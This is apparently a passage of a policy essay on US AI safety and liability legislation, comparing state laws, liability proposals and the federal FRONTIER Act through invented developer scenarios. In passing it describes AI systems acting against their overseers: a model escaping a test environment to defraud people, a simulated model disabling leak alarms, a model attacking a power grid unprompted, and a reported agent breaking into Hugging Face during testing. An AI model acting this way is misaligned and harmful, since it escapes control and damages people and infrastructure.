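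A clear revenue threshold probably reassured start-ups, because companies know their revenue and very few have as much as $500 million. But Newsom's first complaint about SB 1047 was that small models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, and a revenue test exempts more small developers. The test is therefore unlikely to be why he signed SB 53. It more likely helped get the bill signed in New York, where replacing the compute-cost test was part of the deal with Hochul.

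Industry support is difficult to separate from the content of the bills. Anthropic liked SB 53 partly because it avoided detailed technical rules, so its endorsement may have been a result of the narrower duties rather than a separate reason the bill passed. Illinois is a better test, because SB 315 added an audit requirement and both large developers still supported it. They may have expected the audit to add little burden, since they already had to write frameworks for California. They may also have preferred rules that bound their competitors too. Either way, their support suggests that large developers will accept outside checks on commitments they have written themselves, which is a weaker requirement than a general duty to make their models safe.

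The Californian law and Hochul's decision to sign both date from 2025, so accidents in 2026 cannot explain them. Such accidents could have influenced Illinois, but its legislature sent the bill to Pritzker on 26 June, so any later in the summer came too late to win votes. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, spoke of protection against "the most catastrophic risks". Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators modelled the bill on the two earlier laws to further a national standard they thought was missing at the federal level.

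Copying made passage easier because an Illinois legislator could point to two large states with nearly the same rules, and a developer that already followed those rules had less reason to oppose a third set. Because of the copying, the three laws are also weaker evidence than three independent successes would be, particularly as all three governors were Democrats. Illinois did, however, add a duty missing from the first two laws without losing the support of OpenAI or Anthropic.

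## Liability bills aimed at large developers

California, New York and Illinois did not change the law of compensation. Other proposals would change who pays when a large model causes a disaster. An Illinois bill would have protected the developers of the largest models from some claims. A policy researcher wants to protect any developer that passes an outside inspection, and a campaign group wants large developers to pay for catastrophes however careful they have been.

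### A shield for the largest models

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, a developer that met certain conditions would not have been liable for "critical harms". OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

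A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If an engineer relied on a model's bad advice and a bridge collapsed, the victims could probably have sued the developer as before, because a person had made the decision.

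To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a summary of its test results. The protection did not cover harm that the developer caused intentionally or recklessly. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards, security, use of outside assessors and plans for monitoring the model. The bill set no minimum standard for any of these. The developer could redact trade secrets, and nobody had to approve or audit the document.

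A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Following another state's "substantially similar" framework also counted, so a developer that already complied with California's SB 53 might not have needed to do anything more.

The developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release". If it had promised to watch for customers planning attacks but dismissed the monitoring team a month after release, it would apparently have kept its protection unless a court found the dismissal reckless.

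SB 3444 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations or its computing cost more than $100 million. California's SB 1047 had used the same two thresholds to impose duties on developers, and required a model to exceed both. SB 3444 would instead have given developers above either threshold protection from liability. A company with a $20 million model would still have faced ordinary negligence claims for the same disaster. The bill would also have reversed the usual incentive to stay below a threshold. A developer that had spent $95 million on training could have bought the protection with a little over $5 million of extra computing, whether or not that improved the model.

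The harm threshold is even harder to justify. If a developer's carelessness caused $900 million in damage, the victims could have claimed all of it, but if it caused $1.1 billion, they might have been able to claim nothing. A defender of the bill could argue for limiting how much a company pays, since it can insure against ordinary claims but one enormous claim could destroy it. The bill, however, removed the whole claim.

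PPC Land reports that critics found the Illinois bill unusually permissive. In its favour, it denied protection to reckless developers and gave other developers a reason to publish safety plans. But California already required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the bill would have taken away victims' claims in return for work that the largest companies mostly had to do anyway.

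The bill went to a committee on AI and social media on 18 February and seems to have stalled there. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026), which showed no further action by June. Most bills never reach a vote, so this is weak evidence of what legislators thought of it.

Senator Rachel Ventura introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) in the Illinois General Assembly the day after Cunningham introduced his bill. It would have let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The legislature instead passed SB 315, with OpenAI's support, which neither reduces nor adds to developers' liability.

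### Protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for company-based regulation with Ketan Ramakrishnan, thinks a developer should have to do more than publish a plan. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a government commission that would license several private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose a body, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, they would be immune from tort suits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. Scherer proposed a similar exchange in 2016, with a public agency as the certifier.

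The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or a developer's own use of a model. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and started defrauding people, the company would be liable as it is now. Claims under civil rights, consumer protection and other statutes would also remain available.

Competing certifiers might attract customers by being lenient. To deter this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified. Cautious companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known for approving anybody. But the penalty is so severe that a commission might hesitate to use it against a certifier that had approved half the industry.

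Ball also describes a weaker version, in which the full protection applies only below some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, either a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer could lose its protection entirely. SB 3444 did the opposite, protecting developers only when the damage was enormous. Ball points out that the law would have to name a neutral party to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

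He gives no size threshold. A threshold is less necessary in a voluntary scheme than in a compulsory one, because a company that finds the certificate too expensive can stay out. But a small developer that stays out might lack protection that its larger rivals could afford, and Scherer's plan had the same weakness.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of a bill on private certification, which Senator Jerry McNerney wrote and Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

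The signed act contains no safe harbour. It requires the Government Operations Agency to develop, by 1 January 2028, criteria for choosing "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. An auditor may charge the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

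A good audit may therefore help a developer persuade a jury that it was careful, and a bad one may help the victim. Under the act, failing to meet one of these standards also does not by itself make anyone liable. Developers would have much less reason to volunteer than under Ball's plan, because they would be paying for audits that could be used as evidence against them.

The bill shrank in other ways during 2026. The January version would have created a new state commission, but the final act gives the work to an existing agency. A later version, described in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits. The final definition covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

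The Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to none. Senator McNerney's office describes it as voluntary, flexible, and the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. The law has no size threshold. Its easy passage shows that California legislators will support outside inspection when it is voluntary and the law on compensation barely changes.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would declare the development of frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity". Courts already apply strict liability to such activities, which include blasting and storing explosives.

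The act would cover a developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, though the number is in square brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. The model would also have to handle at least two kinds of mental task and be capable of causing a catastrophe. The act sets no revenue or spending test. It would cover Tarn, the invented laboratory that sells nothing, but not a company that spent $2 million training a model on virology data.

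The act would treat harm as catastrophic if it killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. It would add up the harm from all of a developer's models over any 12 months, even if the deaths and injuries came from separate events. The harm threshold would therefore act as a second size test. If a model with 300 million users gave fatal medical advice to 100 of them in a year, its developer would be strictly liable, but a rival whose equally bad model had 3 million users might cause only one death and avoid strict liability.

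It would also make individual claims awkward. A factory owner who lost $3 million would have to show that total property losses exceeded $1 billion, or that the accident met one of the other tests. The neighbour in the ammonia case could claim only if Northfield's models had injured at least 499 other people within 12 months, or if her injury was part of another kind of catastrophe they had caused.

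The act would make only frontier developers liable. It would exempt cloud companies, universities, ordinary users, and businesses that use or resell a model, although they might still be liable under other laws. A developer could not use a contract to pass the cost to its customers. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them.

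This partly solves the problem of Docket, the small company that fine-tunes somebody else's open model for lawyers. Docket would be exempt, but victims of a catastrophe could claim against the company that published the original model for five years after its release, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

The Future of Life Institute also published a companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Both bills are templates with a blank for the state's name. It is unclear whether any state legislator has introduced either one.

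### Federal liability without a size test

Two federal proposals would add liability for developers of every size. One of them is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would let individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. A developer would also be strictly liable for a defective AI system that was unreasonably dangerous when used or foreseeably misused.

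A "developer" under this bill is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A seven-person start-up would have the same liability as OpenAI. If a system violated a product safety law, a court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks the law addressed. If the system complied with the law, the court could take that into account but still find it defective.

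Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released a much larger discussion draft on 18 March 2026. Its title, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence*, abbreviates to TRUMP AMERICA AI. The draft would require every chatbot developer to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set minimum safeguards, and state attorneys general could sue for damages on behalf of residents. This duty would not help an injured person who had never used the chatbot, such as the woman next door to the warehouse.

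A separate title of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* would let private people sue over defective AI systems, according to a summary from Senator Blackburn's office. That title appears to copy much of the AI LEAD Act. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) that claimants would not need to propose a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable".

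The Blackburn draft has size thresholds, but they apply to other duties. The FTC would define a "covered entity" with tests such as $500 million in yearly revenue, the same figure as in the state laws. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) lists ethics training among these entities' duties. Developers whose models meet the draft's threshold of 10^26 operations would have to let the Department of Energy evaluate those models, and could not deploy them until they complied. Barnes & Thornburg puts the fine for refusing at no less than $1 million a day.

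Blackburn therefore separates inspection from compensation. She would limit the most intrusive inspections to the largest models but let victims sue a developer of any size. This fits Heim and Koessler's view that compute is useful for choosing what to examine and unsuitable for deciding who pays. (The FRONTIER Act's size tests also trigger duties such as audits.)

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that a freestanding federal claim would depart from the tradition of leaving product liability to state law. But the think tank praises a rule requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States whom victims can serve with court papers. That would help anyone trying to sue a company like the invented foreign laboratory Varga.

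Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by 24 March, according to Barnes & Thornburg. She was running for governor (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026), so the draft may need another sponsor.

### Who pays for a $2 billion accident

A hypothetical case shows how much liability depends on a bill's design. Northfield, a developer, trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $225 million. It publishes a safety plan, follows it and releases its test results. A gang then rents the model under a false name, tells it to extort money from electricity companies and leaves it running over a weekend.

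The model breaks into a grid operator's control system. When nobody pays the ransom, it burns out dozens of large transformers and ruins machinery in nearby factories, causing $2 billion in damage. Nobody is hurt, and the police never find the gang. Northfield's plan did not include tests on industrial control systems, although two of its competitors had begun to run them.

| Rule | What the victims must prove against Northfield | Who pays |
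|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Northfield was careless, and this caused the damage | Northfield if they succeed, otherwise the victims |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Northfield was reckless or failed to meet the conditions | probably the victims |
| Ball's plan, with a certificate | Northfield was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | probably the victims |
| California SB 813 | the same as ordinary negligence, with any audit as evidence | the same as ordinary negligence |
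| ARCH Act | the model caused the damage | Northfield |
| AI LEAD Act | careless design or warnings, a broken promise or a defect | Northfield if they succeed, otherwise the victims |
| Blackburn's chatbot duty | no claim, because the victims were not users | the victims |

Many of the victims would have insurance. Their insurers would pay first and then bring the claims against Northfield themselves.

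Under ordinary negligence, the competitors' tests would be important evidence. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as a strong sign of negligence. Northfield would reply that the practice of two companies does not establish a standard. Following its published plan would help Northfield only if the plan itself was reasonable.

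SB 3444 would make the plan far more valuable. The damage exceeds $1 billion, the attack was a crime, and the model carried it out alone. Northfield would probably owe nothing, even if a jury would have found it careless for leaving out the tests. But if the gang had directed every step, that would have been meaningful human intervention, so the damage would not be a "critical harm" and the victims could sue for negligence.

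Ball's protection would cover Northfield because a criminal misused the model. If an honest electricity company had instead asked the model to check its defences, and the model had attacked the grid without being asked, Northfield would have no safe harbour, because nobody would have misused the model. Outside the case of weapons, SB 3444 protected developers only when the model acted on its own. Ball's seems a better place to draw the line, because a developer has more influence over what its model does unprompted than over what criminals decide to do with it.

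Under the ARCH Act, the safety plan would not affect Northfield's liability. Northfield might argue that the gang caused the damage, and the Act does not mention criminal misuse. However, the Act bars the defence that the model acted autonomously, and its findings attribute every catastrophe a model causes to the people who designed, trained and released it.

The AI LEAD Act falls between the two. The victims would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a model that refused to attack control systems, would have reduced the risk. They would have a good case if a competitor's model already refused.

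### Carelessness that victims cannot see

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the case for the ARCH Act, argues that victims cannot prove their claims because they cannot see the evidence about a model's design, training and safety, which is held by a few companies. The grid operator, for example, might never learn that Northfield's engineers had discussed the missing tests and decided not to run them to save money. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) agrees that secrecy at many laboratories makes it hard to establish who is liable, but proposes better safety documentation as the remedy, modelled on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software.

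Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order a company to hand over its documents, and victims of $2 billion in damage would have lawyers able to search them. The state laws on published frameworks and the Illinois audits will also produce evidence before anyone sues. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. A legislature could adopt any of these measures without making careful companies pay damages.

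None of them helps if the company never recorded the decision or if nobody knows what a careful developer would have done. Strict liability would help, but the victims would still have to prove causation, which can be just as hard. If the gang had used three companies' models, the grid operator would need to know which one the gang used to break in, and the best evidence might be in the developers' usage logs.

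Another reason for strict liability, unrelated to evidence, is that even a careful developer creates some risk, and under negligence other people bear the cost of it. A commentary on SB 1047 published by the Institute for Law & AI applies a standard point from economics: companies produce too much of something when other people bear part of the cost, and strict liability makes them pay for the harm they cause.

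Ball objects that AI is too general for developer liability to work. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used the telephone, or an electricity company because a criminal used a computer. He imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. If the finder had to pay for all the harm that drinkers later caused, nobody would sell the water. The finder would also collect only a small part of the benefit, so charging for all the harm could discourage an activity that does far more good than harm.

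Comparing models to telephones has the same weakness as comparing them to laptops in the debate over SB 1047, because a developer can train a model to refuse many dangerous requests. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, but his own scheme would be voluntary. His argument works better against liability for every misuse of a model than against the ARCH Act, which is limited to catastrophes.

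### Developers that cannot pay

A size threshold exempts the companies least able to pay for a disaster, so the exemption usually makes little difference to how much victims recover. A developer with $20 million that caused $2 billion in damage could pay only one cent per dollar of damage, whatever the law said. Critics can argue that the exemption leaves victims with nothing, but the ARCH Act would leave existing negligence claims against small developers in place.

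The larger loss may be that developers take too few precautions. Suppose Northfield faces a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion disaster and could halve the risk by spending $5 million on extra tests. The tests would prevent $10 million a year in expected damage, so society would benefit from them. But suppose Northfield's assets and insurance come to only $600 million. Under strict liability, the tests would reduce its expected payments from $6 million to $3 million. Northfield would be spending $5 million to save $3 million, so it might well skip the tests. They would pay for themselves only if it had at least $1 billion at stake.

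A negligence rule works better in this example. If a court would consider Northfield careless for skipping the tests, running them would free the company from liability and save it the full $6 million. This works only if the court finds out that the company skipped them. Still, the example suggests that strict liability suits companies that can pay for most of the damage they might cause, while a smaller company may respond better to specific duties that somebody checks before an accident. This is a reasonable argument for a size threshold in a liability law, but the threshold should then measure the company's wealth. The ARCH Act measures training compute, so it would cover Northfield despite its modest assets.

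Northfield's victims would recover at most $600 million of their $2 billion. The proposals differ on where victims could seek the rest. Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that used the model, such as the warehouse in the ammonia case, could be held liable in place of an insolvent developer. Customers might then ask to see a developer's insurance before buying, which would be a useful private check, but a small customer could go bankrupt over a fault it had no way to find.

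The ARCH Act would protect those customers. It would let victims pursue a parent company only if the parent had day-to-day managerial authority over the development, training, evaluation or release of models, so a rich parent that left that work to the laboratory would not have to pay. SB 1047's rule on related companies would have gone further.

None of this would cover Northfield's $1.4 billion shortfall if nobody involved has the money. The ARCH Act has neither the compensation fund nor the compulsory insurance that Delvaux proposed in 2016. A legislature could add a shared fund that every large developer would pay into after a disaster. If ten companies qualified, covering the shortfall would cost each of them $140 million. They would object to paying for a competitor's mistakes, but they would also have a strong interest in making that competitor act responsibly.

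### Insurance and the fear of unlimited claims

The Future of Life Institute says a single failure could do more damage than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". That is a good reason to move the cost away from victims, but it also creates a problem for a bill with no limit on damages. If no insurer can absorb the loss, a developer will have trouble buying enough insurance and may go bankrupt.

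Ball draws a warning from the history of American liability law. Courts made it much easier to sue manufacturers from the 1960s onwards. By the 1980s, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, along with day-care providers and town governments, could not afford insurance or sometimes could not get it at all. Ball attributes this to uncertainty about what courts would award. Many states later limited some kinds of damages, which he thinks made the system more predictable.

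AI developers would be harder to insure in one respect because nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to know how likely they are. If an insurer knew that the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster was 1%, it would charge $20 million plus its costs and profit. That $20 million would be 4% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and about 0.04% for one with $47 billion. An insurer that cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.01% will charge for the worse case or refuse to insure the developer.

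A limit on damages would make the risk easier to insure, but victims would bear any losses above it. The European Parliament's proposal of 2020 shows how little they may get if the limit is low. A legislature could set a high limit, require insurance up to that amount and use a fund to cover the remainder. The fund might also get more of the money to victims. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of what American defendants pay in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and administration, compared with about 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

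Supporters of the ARCH Act could answer that a company unable to insure a product should perhaps not release it. This argument is persuasive for a model that might help somebody kill thousands of people. It is less persuasive for a model that would save many lives in medicine but carries a small, poorly understood risk of disaster, because the people who would have benefited cannot sue if the model is withheld.

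Liability bills aimed at large developers would hurt open models most. Ball argues that almost any liability rule would become strict in practice for a company that publishes its model's parameters, since a court could always find that a closed model would have been safer. The ARCH Act would add five years of explicit strict liability for foreseeable catastrophes, but it would not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer that wanted to keep publishing could stay below that threshold, but the open models available to start-ups and universities would then fall further behind closed ones.

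## Federal bills and the fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier developers, would give them much the same duties as the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would put the very largest under closer inspection. It would also preempt state law on these duties, meaning that states could no longer impose them. According to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, preemption met opposition as soon as the bill's sponsors suggested it in June 2026.

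### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covered worker training, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925.

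Under the draft, a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had over $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and as a large frontier developer if they had over $500 million. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue condition for the lowest tier, adds spending tests to the higher tiers, and creates a third tier for very large developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

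These changes affect three of the four invented companies described earlier. Tarn, the laboratory that sells nothing, had no duties under the draft but would have the lightest set under the bill. Varga, the foreign laboratory, moves up to the large tier because of its research spending. Holloway was a large developer under the draft because of its grocery sales, but it moves down under the bill because its AI budget is too small for the large tier.

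The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the draft. But the draft also required them to report any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which the bill leaves out. In the ammonia case, the draft might have required Northfield to report the simulation in which its model switched off the leak alarms, if its safeguards were supposed to prevent that, but the bill probably would not.

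The sponsors also dropped the draft's section protecting whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that employees would have no way to report a violation of the act. Employees could use the bill's confidential channel, which is open to the public, to report a critical safety incident, but not to report that a developer is ignoring its own safety framework. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, adds that employees who use the channel could be fired for it.

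### Duties and penalties by tier

The table lists the main duties in the text that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | a report with each new or substantially modified model, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
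| Large | a published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, summaries of internal risks every three months, registration | $1 million per violation per day, or $10,000 a day for failing to register |
| Very large | continuous review by a licensed outside verifier | $1 million per violation per day |

California's penalty clause covers only large developers, but the federal penalties would apply to every tier. If Tarn published a model report 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million. Daily penalties are also much harder to treat as a cost of doing business. A developer that saved $5 million a year by ignoring its duties could owe more than that by the sixth day.

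State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue for these penalties. States would therefore keep a role in enforcement but not in writing the rules.

The proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This could make the federal rules stricter than the state laws, which let developers choose their safety standards. The Under Secretary could, for example, require tests on industrial control systems. But the bill only says that the minimums must address a list of topics, so a different Under Secretary might require little more than a paragraph on each.

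The bill would improve on the New York and Illinois laws in one respect. If a foreign intelligence service copied Northfield's model, Northfield would have to report the theft even if nobody was hurt.

Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal test. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, incident reports would go to the Under Secretary in confidence, and Congress would receive only a yearly summary without the companies' names.

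### Licensed verifiers

Under the June draft, one licensed body would have both checked whether a developer complied with the law and judged whether its safeguards were adequate. The FRONTIER Act separates these jobs. Any competent auditor without a financial interest in the company could do a large developer's yearly audit, which would work much like the audit in Illinois. Only a licensed "independent verification organization" could judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate.

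They are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard can be easy to meet. Suppose a model brings $40 billion a year in benefits and, as in the earlier example, has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion disaster. The model meets the standard by a huge margin, even if its developer has refused to pay for the $5 million tests that would halve the risk. A court might well call that refusal careless, but the verifier would have no grounds under this standard to recommend the tests.

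Each verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier another 7 to say whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government its response and publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill sets no penalty for failing to make a recommended fix, although the Under Secretary's regulations may specify when corrective action is required.

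A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a reason to resist a client who wants an easy assessment.

The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity to take clients, so it would never start if nobody qualified for a licence.

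### Who can suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to frontier developers of every tier, including Tarn. The harm threshold is separate from the size threshold and uses the same figures as California's SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

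Suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for about six weeks before a judge examined the evidence.

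Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. An order would also apply to modified copies of the model. But if Varga had published its model's parameters, the order would bind Docket, the start-up that fine-tunes open models, only if Docket knew of the order and was acting together with Varga.

The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

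Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which reached the press in October 2026, would also use outside evaluators, but only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The company's June proposal selects developers by compute and by revenue or research spending. Suspension would depend instead on the harm a model threatens to cause, so a developer far above the size threshold could still keep a safe model running.

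If officials had to go to a judge first, they could not shut down a company's product by mistake or for political reasons. For a developer earning $47 billion a year from a single model, a wrongful 45-day suspension would cost about $5.8 billion in sales. But if a model were already helping somebody spread a disease, every hour spent preparing a court case would matter. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so going to court first may make little difference when the government has good evidence. It would matter more when the government had only a strong suspicion.

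A third approach is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have brought in at least $500 million in revenue the year before. The bill would cover none of the four invented companies. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

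Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it applies only to systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. The FRONTIER Act has no such exception for a loss of control, so the breach might well have been reportable under that act.

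### What the states could no longer require

The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. It has no expiry date. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI systems.

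The word "new" is ambiguous. California's framework duty took effect in January 2026, so the state could argue that it was not new when Congress passed the federal law. The sponsors clearly meant the clause to cover that duty, since a summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the clause's targets. A court might consider the summary, but it is not part of the law.

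The ban on state rules would cover far more companies than the bill's own duties. Federal duties start above 10^26 operations, but the ban protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. The company in the earlier example, which spends $2 million training a model on virology data, would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and no state could require it to publish its safety tests. States have not yet imposed such a duty on small developers, but the bill would prevent them from doing so. The gap would widen if the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold, because the ban would still cover models of any size.

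The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. If it became law on 1 January 2027, states would have to stop enforcing the affected rules immediately, according to the sponsors' reading. The federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later, and the outside reviews no earlier than 2028. The government would have until the end of June to set up a channel for incident reports. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

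### Whether victims could still sue

The FRONTIER Act would not give developers immunity from lawsuits. The neighbour in the ammonia case could still sue Northfield for negligence, because the bill would preserve "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. Negligence and product liability seem to fit that description, though the bill does not name them.

A developer could most easily contest a claim that it failed to warn people. If the victims of the $2 billion power-grid attack argued that Northfield should have disclosed that its model could break into control systems, Northfield could reply that this was a duty to disclose catastrophic risks, which federal law forbids states to impose. The victims would answer that makers of ladders and medicines also have a duty to warn. The victims have the better argument, but a sentence in the bill preserving liability law would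 avoid years of litigation.

It is less clear whether federal preemption would cover state liability laws written specifically for AI developers. The ARCH Act, the model bill described earlier, targets AI developers, so the exemption for general laws would not protect it. But preemption might not cover it anyway, because an order to pay damages is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. California might therefore be able to make large developers strictly liable for catastrophes but not to make them publish a safety plan. That would be strange, because the state has found publication duties much easier to enact.

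The bill does give licensed verifiers immunity. Victims could sue one only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they could show by clear and convincing evidence that it had caused the harm through wilful misconduct. Nobody was injured in the power-grid attack, so the victims could not sue Northfield's verifier even if it had deliberately lied in its report, though the government could still revoke its licence. The immunity may be necessary to attract verifiers, since few small auditing firms would risk a billion-dollar claim, but it leaves victims with one fewer party to sue if the developer is bankrupt.

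### Earlier attempts to stop state laws

In 2025 the federal budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House then tried to discourage state laws without a new statute. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

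Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, argued within days that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force can only ask a court to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

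Lawsuits can pressure a state to change its law even without a court victory. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Colorado act, and in May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits gave Colorado a reason to replace the act, though it may have had others.

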